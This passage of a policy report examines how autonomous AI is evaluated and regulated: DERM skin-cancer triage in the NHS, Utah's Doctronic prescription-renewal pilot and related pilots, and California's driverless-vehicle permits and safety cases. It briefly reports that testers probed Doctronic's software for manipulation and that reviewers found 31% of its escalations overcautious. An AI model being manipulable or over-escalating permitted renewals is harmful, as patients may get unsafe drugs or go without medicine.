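| DERM-005 (Marsden and Kemos) | DERM | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4) |
| DERM-005 (Marsden and Kemos) | Teledermatology | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1) |

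DERM found about as many cancers as the doctors did, but neither study formally tested for equivalence. NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, which is weaker than finding evidence that it is equally sensitive. In DERM-003, the reference standard for any lesion without a biopsy was a single dermatologist's opinion. The specificity results are less favourable, as dermatologists who saw patients in person cleared far more of the harmless lesions than DERM did. Marsden and Kemos reported that DERM identified significantly more lesions that needed no biopsy or urgent referral than teledermatologists did, but on NICE's measure the two were almost level.

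Data from routine use are more plentiful but have gaps. Skin Analytics gave NICE records of 85,955 lesions, in which DERM's sensitivity was 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma, the most dangerous common type. Only 27,747 of those lesions had been assessed by a recent version of the software and had a known final outcome. Patients whom DERM discharges do not normally have a biopsy, so a missed cancer enters the data only if somebody finds it later. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a newer analysis, reports sensitivity between 94.6% and 98.1%, depending on the type of lesion. All its authors work for Skin Analytics.

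### What "99.8% accuracy" means

When DERM received its CE mark, Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* advertised 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, traces both figures to a white paper written for an NHS England programme, where they refer only to melanoma. The company's own monitoring puts DERM's accuracy in ruling out skin cancer in general at 99.5%.

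Even a negative predictive value of 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these patients do not have cancer. If 60 of 1,000 eligible patients had cancer, DERM would discharge about 395 patients without cancer and 2 with it, assuming a sensitivity of 97% and the 42% specificity that the company used in its economic model. That gives 99.5%, but discharging all 1,000 patients would give 94%.

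DERM is also much less selective than ChestLink was in the Danish study. In this example, it closes about 40% of eligible cases, or 30% of all urgent referrals once the quarter of lesions it can't assess are included. The 30% figure matches the estimate in NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

### What a second reader adds

Many hospitals have a dermatologist check DERM's discharges, a step the NHS calls a *second read*. NICE reported that second readers at two NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges. Most of those patients can't have had cancer, given how few cancers DERM misses. The dermatologists were mostly being cautious, which used up much of the time the software was meant to save.

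The second read does find some cancers. NICE's outside reviewers estimated that if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, a second read would raise it to about 98%. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that dropping the second read would save a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments. Roughly 7,500 of those referrals would be eligible for DERM and 450 of them would have cancer, so at those sensitivities the second read would catch about 14 cancers that DERM missed. Whether the second read is worth keeping depends largely on what dermatologists would find in the 900 appointments saved by dropping it.

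The savings are uncertain, partly because some discharged patients have other skin conditions and may join the non-urgent queue. NIHR ARC KSS, a regional research collaboration, modelled DERM with and without second reads and found savings for the NHS compared with face-to-face appointments. But the results of its separate analysis of costs and health effects varied by site, and it found higher costs and worse health at Chelsea and Westminster, a pioneer of autonomous use.

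### NICE's change of mind

NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024) called for more research before the NHS used DERM. After a formal challenge, a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, under which the committee should consider whether a product has likely benefits and whether the NHS can manage the risks while evidence accumulates. The panel concluded that the committee's own findings should have led to a recommendation. The final guidance of May 2025 allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. NICE therefore changed its position more because it applied a different test than because it had new evidence about accuracy.

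In March 2026, NICE also downgraded a comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology from essential to supporting evidence in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*. That change is questionable, since teledermatology is the service DERM would partly replace.

The guidance still requires a health professional to review results for people with black or brown skin. DERM-003 included nobody with black skin, and only 1% of people in DERM-005 had black skin. Data accumulate slowly because Black and Asian people account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK. Skin Analytics reported no missed cancers among people with the two darkest skin types on the standard six-point scale, but NICE considered the numbers too small to be conclusive. Finding all of 20 cancers, for example, would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 14%.

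Human review may not solve the problem either. The company says doctors are less accurate on darker skin. Cancers on the palms and soles, which are relatively more common in Black and Asian people, go straight to a dermatologist because DERM can't assess them.

### Where DERM runs without a second reader

Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London was using Skin Analytics' DERM software to discharge patients without a dermatologist's check by December 2024, according to the hospital's *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access* (2024). Two months later, DERM received a CE mark that Skin Analytics promoted as the world's first legal authorisation of its kind. DERM already had a class IIa mark under the UK's separate system, according to the company. The same trust's West Middlesex hospital followed in July 2025. Skin Analytics' *From Pilot to Autonomous AI* also lists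 the NHS in Suffolk and North East Essex as a user.

Far more places use DERM in some form. Twenty-five trusts were using it by the time Bradford joined in April 2026, according to Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026). In October, Skin Analytics announced a three-year rollout to all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, covering another 9 million people. These figures do not show how many trusts have dropped the second read. NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they are running the system. Even then, it wants a second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years. Skin Analytics puts these patients at 2% to 4% of the total.

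In June 2026, Skin Analytics launched DERM Zero, which has class III clearance to make the same decisions outside clinics using an ordinary smartphone, according to Medical Design Development's *Smartphone App Provides Clinical-grade Skin Cancer Check*.

### What outsiders can see of a European clearance

A company that wants a CE mark for a higher-risk device chooses a notified body and pays it to review the evidence. National authorities appoint and monitor these bodies, but their reviews are confidential. The FDA also charges companies fees, but it publishes a summary of the evidence behind each authorisation, so outsiders can check and dispute its account of IDx-DR's results.

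EU law requires makers of class III devices such as DERM to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, but does not require one for class IIb software such as ChestLink. Software belongs in class III if decisions based on it could cause death or irreversible harm, and in class IIb if they could cause serious harm. A missed lung cancer can be as deadly as a missed melanoma, so ChestLink's lower class needs some explanation, but neither Oxipit nor its notified body has to publish one.

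A confidential review can still be thorough, since a notified body may see far more data than a journal article contains. Skin Analytics says its notified body continues to review DERM's safety reports. But outsiders have to take the quality of these reviews largely on trust. Much of what they know about DERM's weaknesses, including the overturned discharges and the lack of patients with black skin, comes from NICE, which had to advise the NHS on whether to use it. For ChestLink, they rely heavily on Plesner and colleagues' study of 1,529 X-rays.

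## Agreement with doctors: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is judging Doctronic's chatbot mainly by how often doctors agree with it. Researchers can check eye software against an expert reading centre and skin software against a biopsy, but prescription renewals have no comparable standard. Two competent doctors can disagree about the same request, and a patient who stays on the wrong medicine may not come to harm for months.

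Utah also gave permission at an earlier stage. IDx ran its trial before applying to the FDA, whereas Utah lets companies operate to get the evidence. The main reason for such agreements, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is to find out whether a rule needs updating.

### What the state agreed to

State officials and Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the service launched in January 2026. In the text published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software renews a prescription as agreed, and not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal. The promises apply only while Doctronic keeps to the terms, and they don't cover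 its other services, such as $39 video visits with doctors. Because the state neither endorses nor approves the product, Doctronic needs written permission to mention the agreement in its advertising.

The software may renew only the drugs on a fixed list. The list has about 190 entries, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), and excludes controlled drugs and injections. Most are common long-term medicines, such as statins, blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives. But the original list also included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, all of which can be dangerous if renewed carelessly.

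### From identity check to pharmacy

Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, sets out the steps of a renewal:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, and checks that the name matches. If it can't, it turns the patient away and gives them an address for technical support.
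3. Doctronic looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a Utah doctor.
4. The chatbot asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests that the treatment requires.
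5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.
6. An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy, and Doctronic tells the pharmacist that it came from an AI. A pharmacist with doubts can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and they must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

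The checks on identity and the existing prescription use documents and outside records, but the medical screening depends much more on the patient's own answers. A patient who doesn't know their kidneys are failing can answer every question honestly and still get a renewal that a recent blood test would have ruled out.

### When doctors review the renewals

The agreement has three phases. In phase 1, a doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. In phase 2, the software sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients directly to pharmacies, and doctors review all of them afterwards. In phase 3, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

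The AI therefore begins deciding renewals itself in phase 2. A doctor who reviews a renewal afterwards may catch a mistake, but the patient may already be taking the pills.

Later official accounts can obscure this. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes only phase 3 as partly autonomous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that a licensed physician approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". A doctor who approves only the protocol may never see the individual patient's request, so that approval is not human sign-off.

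The state has also changed the condition for leaving phase 1. The signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients, but the Office now describes the original rule as 250 prescriptions in total. Under the new rule, each group of medicines leaves phase 1 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office's approval.

This is an improvement because, under the old rule, the software could have completed phase 1 almost entirely on blood pressure pills and then started renewing blood thinners by itself. If the groups match the nine or so drug classes on the original list, doctors will have to approve about 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase 2.

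The agreement lists the measures that Doctronic must report in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Office has to decide whether the results are good enough.

### How far the software has got

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that the pilot was still in phase 1. Doctors were still approving every renewal in July, when Perrone reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

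The agreement's twelve-month term began at signing, so it ended in October 2026, after about nine months of live service. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year. In its public answers, the Office mentions up to two extensions. That seems to be the general rule under Utah law, so a second extension for Doctronic would presumably require a change to the contract.

According to those answers, which also cover the pilots Utah announced in October 2026, any continuation is the Office's decision. They don't say whether the Office has made that decision, or whether any group of medicines has reached phase 2. As of December 2026, calling Doctronic an AI that already renews prescriptions alone therefore goes further than the state's published accounts.

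### The company's study of urgent care

Doctronic's application relied on a study that compared the company's AI with the clinicians who handled 500 urgent-care video and online visits. Pavelle co-wrote the study. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%.

The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases and the treatment plans in only 4, so in at least 91 cases the AI and the clinician named different illnesses but supposedly agreed on what to do. That can happen in urgent care, where the advice for several minor infections is much the same, so matching treatment plans is a fairly easy test to pass.

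The study provides even less evidence about renewals. Urgent-care clinicians decide what to do about a new problem, whereas renewing a prescription requires judging whether a long-term treatment still suits the patient. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy itself warned against treating the two settings as interchangeable.

### Why a second reviewer raises the agreement rate

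In early results from the pilot, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations endorsed 91% of them, and at least one of two doctors endorsed 97%.

The second figure is higher because it counts a renewal as an agreement if either doctor approves it. The second doctor can overturn the first doctor's refusal but not an approval, so the second opinion can only raise the score.

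Suppose both doctors reviewed every recommended renewal and each endorsed 91% of them. Adding the two figures gives 182%, which counts the renewals that both endorsed twice. Since 97% had at least one endorsement, both doctors must have endorsed 182 − 97 = 85%. The same reviews would then support three different headlines:

| What counts as agreement | Share of recommended renewals |
|---|---|
| Both doctors endorse the renewal | 85% |
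| The first doctor endorses it | 91% |
| At least one doctor endorses it | 97% |

On the same assumption, the doctors would have agreed with each other on 88% of cases, both endorsing 85% and both refusing 3%. This would fit a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But if the second doctor saw only the disputed cases, these results aren't enough to calculate the 85% or the 88%.

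A second opinion is still useful, because some refusals reflect one doctor's habits rather than a mistake by the software. If refusals came only from habit and were unrelated to each other, both doctors would have refused the same renewal in less than 1% of cases (0.09 × 0.09). Both refused in 3% of cases, so some of the recommendations probably had a real problem.

Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend about 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would endorse. A doctor can stop those 22 in phase 1, but they would go to the pharmacy in phase 2.

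Reviewers also judged 31% of the software's escalations to be overcautious. The other 69% presumably did need a doctor's attention. The state's slides describe overcaution as good, and it is certainly safer than failing to escalate when a doctor is needed, but patients may run out of medicine while they wait for a doctor.

### What agreement and an absence of incidents can show

A doctor who approves a renewal is predicting that it will do more good than harm. Testing that prediction would mean following the patients to see whether their blood pressure stayed under control and whether they had side effects or ended up in hospital.

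Agreement includes cases where the doctor and the software make the same mistake, which is especially likely if they rely on the same information. For example, if a patient forgets to mention a new medicine and it doesn't appear in Surescripts, both can approve a dangerous combination.

The Office reported no serious safety incidents in its status update. Doctronic itself had used a published scale to rate the cases in which doctors disagreed with its software, and its ratings ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. The Office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

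If all 1,250 cases in phases 1 and 2 passed without a serious event, the upper limit on the rate would fall from the 1.2% calculated earlier for 250 cases to about 0.24%, or 1 in 417. Even that record would not rule out as many as 240 serious events per 100,000 renewals.

The 1,250 cases also combine two systems. Doctors can block bad renewals in phase 1, so its results measure the software and a doctor together. Only the 1,000 phase 2 patients would show how the software performs alone, and even if none of them had an event, that would rule out only event rates above 0.3%.

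Some serious events may also go unrecorded. Doctronic has to report the harms it learns of, but a patient who collapses at home may go to a hospital where the staff don't know about the pilot.

Outside testers found potential weaknesses when they tried to manipulate the software. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits would stop the software from authorising controlled drugs. Doctors' agreement with ordinary renewals does not show how well those limits would hold up against patients who try to deceive the software.

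### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that judgement, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

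They also objected that nobody had consulted them before the launch. Perrone reported that, according to the board's head, members had learned of the program from the news. Perrone also reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program was a doctor. In its proposal, Doctronic had described the pilot as an opportunity for the medical board to learn and had promised to share the results with the board.

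The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. It also complained that the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting. It refused to suspend the pilot, because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

That was a good reason not to stop phase 1, but it did not address the board's main concern, which was what would happen once doctors no longer approved each renewal. The state has since involved the board more closely, and a working group of board members now comments on proposals for new pilots.

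Other critics have focused on the evidence and on accountability. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026 found meaningful safeguards but limited evidence from before the launch, and found that questions about who is accountable remained unresolved. The American College of Physicians has also objected, as has Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law whom the State of Utah lists as a member of its advisory group on healthcare AI.

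### Are ordinary renewals any better informed?

Critics had pointed out that Doctronic can renew a prescription without seeing the patient's full medical record. The state gave its most substantial answer in the May 2026 memorandum. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that a full record is much more informative than a list of filled prescriptions. A record may contain recent blood tests, a new diagnosis, or a note that another doctor has stopped the medicine. But the Office argued that many ordinary renewals don't use this information either:

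- In primary care, a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests and gives each one limited attention.
- Online doctors renew long-term medicines for patients they have never met, usually without earlier records.
- Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists give emergency refills of non-controlled drugs without the prescriber's approval.

Requiring full records would therefore hold Doctronic to a higher standard than several existing services. It would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

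The board compares the software with a careful doctor who reassesses the patient, while the Office compares it with the renewals patients often get. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the Office's requires data on the quality of ordinary renewals. The memorandum acknowledges that national data on how closely doctors review each request are limited. Utah could collect some data by having reviewers assess a mix of Doctronic and ordinary renewals without telling them which were which.

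The Office also conceded that, in its own examples, a doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know the patient's history. It acknowledged that records matter most in the care of long-term conditions, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

It answered that the list of permitted drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems to conflict with the rest of the memorandum, which gives metformin and statins, both on the list, as examples of drugs for which test results are relevant. The Office also proposed that Doctronic should have current test results on file before it releases certain blood thinners, and a recent blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

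The Office considered requiring full records or a free video visit, leaving the rules unchanged, or adopting a compromise. It recommended the compromise, under which Doctronic encourages patients to share their records or book a free visit and notes the reason if they decline. Those reasons would be useful information, but a patient with an undetected problem could still decline and get a renewal.

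It also proposed asking patients on blood thinners extra screening questions about bleeding, banning automatic renewal of short steroid courses, and removing terms in which Doctronic disclaimed liability for malpractice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since confirmed the removal of flecainide and the headache drug butalbital. Its list of contract changes doesn't mention the extra screening questions.

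The state's strongest argument is that refusing renewals also causes harm. The memorandum cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If Doctronic reaches people who would otherwise go without treatment, it could do more good than harm even with some bad renewals. But the pilot hasn't yet shown that Doctronic reaches these people. Most of its users may be people who would have got their renewal from a doctor a few days later.

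### Utah's other prescribing pilots

Legion Health has a similar agreement for some psychiatric medicines, with explicit pass marks. Clinicians must agree with its software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. They must agree on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review only after the renewal.

Doctronic's early results would fall short of 98% even if an endorsement from one of two reviewers counted as agreement. The comparison is imperfect, because Legion handles different medicines and may count disagreements differently. But if two doctors agree with each other only about 88% of the time, software will have difficulty reaching 98% unless the cases are much easier or the reviewers tend to accept whatever it suggests. In the latter case, a high pass mark would be a poor safeguard, because the reviewers would not be judging each case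 independently.

In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, all of which could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women's pelvic-floor therapy. Neither had started by 8 October, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

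The third company, Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne. With a renewal, a doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. Nolla's software does both, using photographs of the face and answers to set questions. The state has kept the medical risk low by limiting the software to pre-approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. The software must also refuse or escalate cases of severe acne and patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding.

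Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. It also says it has regulatory authorisation, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) includes the same statement as Doctronic's agreement, that the state is not endorsing or approving anything. Nolla's twelve-month term starts at launch rather than at signing, so it won't lose part of the term to preparation as Doctronic did.

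| Company and task | Doctors approve first | Doctors review every case afterwards | Agreement required | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | No figure in the agreement | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% | TechRepublic |
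| Nolla Health, first acne prescriptions | 100 patients | 500 patients | At least 95% | ASCO AI in Oncology; Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |

Accounts differ on how doctors review Nolla's prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one doctor approving each prescription at first, followed by daily and later weekly reviews. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes two independent doctors doing so at first, followed by weekly and later monthly reviews. The Office's version appears in its general answers about pilots that diagnose and treat patients, so it may be a template whose details vary by contract. In both accounts, Nolla's software begins to prescribe without sign-off in the second stage.

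Utah is also trying to rely less on the companies' own figures. An independent evaluation of Doctronic had begun, according to the state's slides for the medical board, but the Office's public answers don't include any results. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the October announcement included outside evaluators. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) reported that the state has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, two large local providers, to test tools and report back.

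For pilots like Nolla's, the Office says outside auditors will check records of the software's decisions, and every case will return to human review after a severe adverse event. These safeguards are better than a company's own monthly report, as long as the auditors publish what they find.

### The FDA and federal law

A state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unsettled whether the software in Nolla's pilot is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needs FDA review and got permission before the pilot started. She also said it is unsettled whether an AI can prescribe or whether federal law reserves that for licensed humans.

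The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's pilot, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This lets the pilot continue, but unlike IDx-DR's authorisation, it is not a finding that the product is safe, and the FDA can still intervene later.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements affect only state rules and do not interfere with the FDA's authority. It also requires each prescription to carry the name of a licensed doctor. Answering Gerke's last question would involve deciding whether a name is enough when the doctor hasn't seen the case. In the meantime, Doctronic carries the legal risk, because its agreement makes it responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

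## Test miles and safety cases: driverless vehicles

California lets a company remove the driver from its cars in stages, much as Utah plans to remove doctors from prescription renewals. The company first tests with a trained driver behind the wheel, then with nobody there, and then applies for a deployment permit to run an ordinary service. But fatal crashes are so rare that cars far more dangerous than human drivers could complete both test stages without a fatal crash. The permit therefore depends heavily on a safety case, which the company writes itself.

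### California's permit stages

Under rules the California DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, light vehicles must drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode at each testing stage. Vehicles with a top speed of 25 mph need only 10,000. Heavy trucks, which the state previously barred, must drive 500,000. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets trucks cover up to 400,000 of those miles at each stage in other states. Level 3 cars, which always need a person ready to take over, skip the driverless stage.

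The miles have to cover the whole operational design domain. A company applying to run driverless cars also reports the previous year's collisions, hard braking and occasions when a car got stuck. The California DMV used to collect reports of every *disengagement*, meaning any time the autonomous mode switched off. It dropped this measure because disengagements gave no meaningful insight into safety, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Test drivers often take over as a precaution, so a careful company could report more disengagements and look less safe.

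The company pays a $3,275 fee and certifies that it has concluded from its own tests that the cars are safe. The department must then be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules don't define that phrase, as the law firm Covington points out, so the department has wide discretion.

A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers commercially. The commission issues pilot permits, which cover free rides, and deployment permits, which let companies charge. Both are available with or without a safety driver. A company needs a DMV deployment permit before it can join the paid programmes, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

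For driverless rides, the commission reviews a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan explains, for example, how passengers find the right car, how they reach a human during the ride, and what the company does if somebody threatens them. It does not cover how well the car drives, which the commission leaves to the DMV.

This division of labour can frustrate objectors. In 2026, San Diego's public transport agency protested against Waymo's plan to expand there, partly because stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 as an example. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, rejected the protest on the commission's behalf because the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road and the commission had already decided not to give cities a veto. Commission staff did ask Waymo for more information about disruptions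 and children riding alone, then approved the expansion on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV had.

### Who holds which permits

According to the California DMV (2026), 26 companies could test with a safety driver in late October 2026, but only six could test without one by 5 November. Four had deployment permits. The table shows those four and Tesla.

| Company | Permission from the DMV | Permission to carry passengers |
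|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driverless deployment in parts of northern and southern California | Driverless deployment, with fares |
| Zoox | Driverless deployment | Driverless pilot, without fares, as of August |
| Nuro | Deployment in San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, at up to 35 mph | Pilot with a safety driver |
| Mercedes-Benz | Level 3 on certain freeways and highways, by day, at up to 40 mph | None, since it sells cars to private owners |
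| Tesla | Testing with a safety driver | Charter permit, as for a limousine company |

The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists the passenger permits for Waymo and Zoox, along with the suspended permits of Cruise, which has since left the business. Nuro announced its pilot permit in May. In late November, Hall (2026) reported in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* that Zoox was charging passengers in Las Vegas but still running an early-rider programme in San Francisco.

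Waymo is far ahead of other driverless vehicle companies. The August decision allowed it to charge for driverless rides in 18 California counties, according to Electrek (2026). CBT News reported that Waymo had logged more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven regulatory approvals before it could charge for a driverless ride. The DMV granted Waymo's current permission in November 2025, before new rules made a safety case compulsory. Zoox had no DMV deployment permit at the end of July 2026, so the DMV approved it after adopting those rules.

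Tesla's service in the San Francisco area is called Robotaxi, but a person sits in the driver's seat. Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* (2026) quoted a commission official confirming that the service is not subject to the safety reporting required of Waymo and Zoox.

### What 50,000 miles can prove

About 1.1 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 2025, according to estimates by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no deadlier than that. If no one dies during the tests, the rule of three gives the distance it needs:

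3 ÷ (1.1 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

This is about 5,500 times the 50,000 miles that California requires at each stage.

The argument comes from *Driving to Safety*, by RAND Corporation researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016). They arrived at 275 million miles, using a slightly lower death rate from 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't establish safety by test driving alone before putting their cars on the market, and that regulators would need other kinds of evidence.

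Less serious events are more common, so testing for them takes fewer miles. The table applies the same calculation to the injury and crash rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Event | Average rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without any event | Multiple of 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.1 | 273 million | 5,500 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 78 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 32 |

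So 50,000 miles is too short to show parity with human drivers even on police-reported crashes. Cars with the average human death rate would complete that distance without a death 99.9% of the time, and cars a hundred times as deadly would still do so about 95% of the time.

All these figures are for showing that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. Showing that it is safer takes much more driving, because the company has to measure a small difference between two low death rates. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

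Companies test for many more miles than the minimum, but still far too few to show that their vehicles' death rate is as low as human drivers'. All the companies with testing permits together drove a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Waymo drove 13 million miles before it charged for driverless rides. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, they would have been compatible with a death rate about 21 times the human average.

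Several things make test miles weaker evidence than the calculation assumes:

- At the first stage, the safety driver prevents some of the crashes that the test is supposed to reveal. Those miles measure the car and the driver together, as the first phase of Utah's pilot measures the software and a doctor together.
- The company changes its software as it goes. Miles that an old version drove are only partly evidence about the new one.
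- The national average includes drunk drivers, motorcycles and fast rural roads. An ordinary taxi driver on city streets probably kills fewer people per mile, so matching that driver would take more than 273 million miles.

The requirement is still useful for finding common faults. If a problem doesn't occur in 50,000 miles, it probably happens less than once every 17,000 miles or so, which is more than a year of driving for a typical American. The test is a reasonable way to catch cars that often get stuck or brake for no reason, and the DMV asks for data on both. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from Sidley, another law firm, notes that no other state requires a specific number of test miles, and cites the RAND research as a reason to doubt the approach. That research is a good reason not to treat 50,000 miles as proof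 of safety, but the requirement can still serve as a first filter.

A large fleet can drive enough miles to provide statistical evidence on deaths. Waymo had roughly 3,000 vehicles by the middle of 2026, according to Electrek. If each covered 100 miles a day, they would drive 273 million miles in two and a half years. But a company builds a fleet of that size only after regulators have let it operate, so most of this evidence comes too late to inform their decision.

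### What goes into a safety case

Since the miles can't show that deaths will be rare, the company has to argue for it from other evidence. The definition in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that safety engineering has kept the system from posing an unreasonable risk. The argument has to address five subjects:

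- **Functional safety:** what happens when a part breaks.
- **Safety of the intended function:** hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example because a sensor can't see through smoke.
- **AI safety:** risks that come from machine learning, such as a model that fails on objects unlike those in its training data.
- **Cybersecurity:** protection of the cars and the systems that support them.
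- **Operational safety:** maintenance, remote staff and the running of the fleet.

The company must also describe 14 areas, by Covington's count, including the delay on the link to remote staff and how it investigates incidents. The department does not prescribe a technical standard, because it found that no single standard covers automated driving. Companies choose their own standards and methods and explain how they applied them.

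The safety case below is invented and much simplified, since a real one can run to thousands of pages. It covers a driverless taxi that works in one city district, day and night, at up to 35 mph, in dry weather or light rain. Its overall claim is that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk to anyone on those streets.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi stays within its permitted conditions | It refuses trips outside the district and pulls over when the weather worsens | Tests at the boundary, sensor tests in rain, logs from driverless testing | Sudden fog or smoke could blind the sensors before the taxi reacts |
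| It avoids people who step into the road | It drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see | Track tests with dummies, simulations, road data on how often people step out | Simulated pedestrians may behave more predictably than real ones |
| It stays safe when a part fails | Brakes, steering and power each have a backup | Tests in which engineers deliberately disable parts | One fault could disable a part and its backup together |
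| Remote staff can help a stuck taxi | Enough trained people are on duty, with a fast connection | Response times, emergency drills | A power cut could leave hundreds of taxis asking for help at once |
| The company finds and corrects new hazards | Staff report problems, and a safety manager can stop the fleet | Outside audits, records of past incidents | Managers may hesitate to stop a fleet that earns money |

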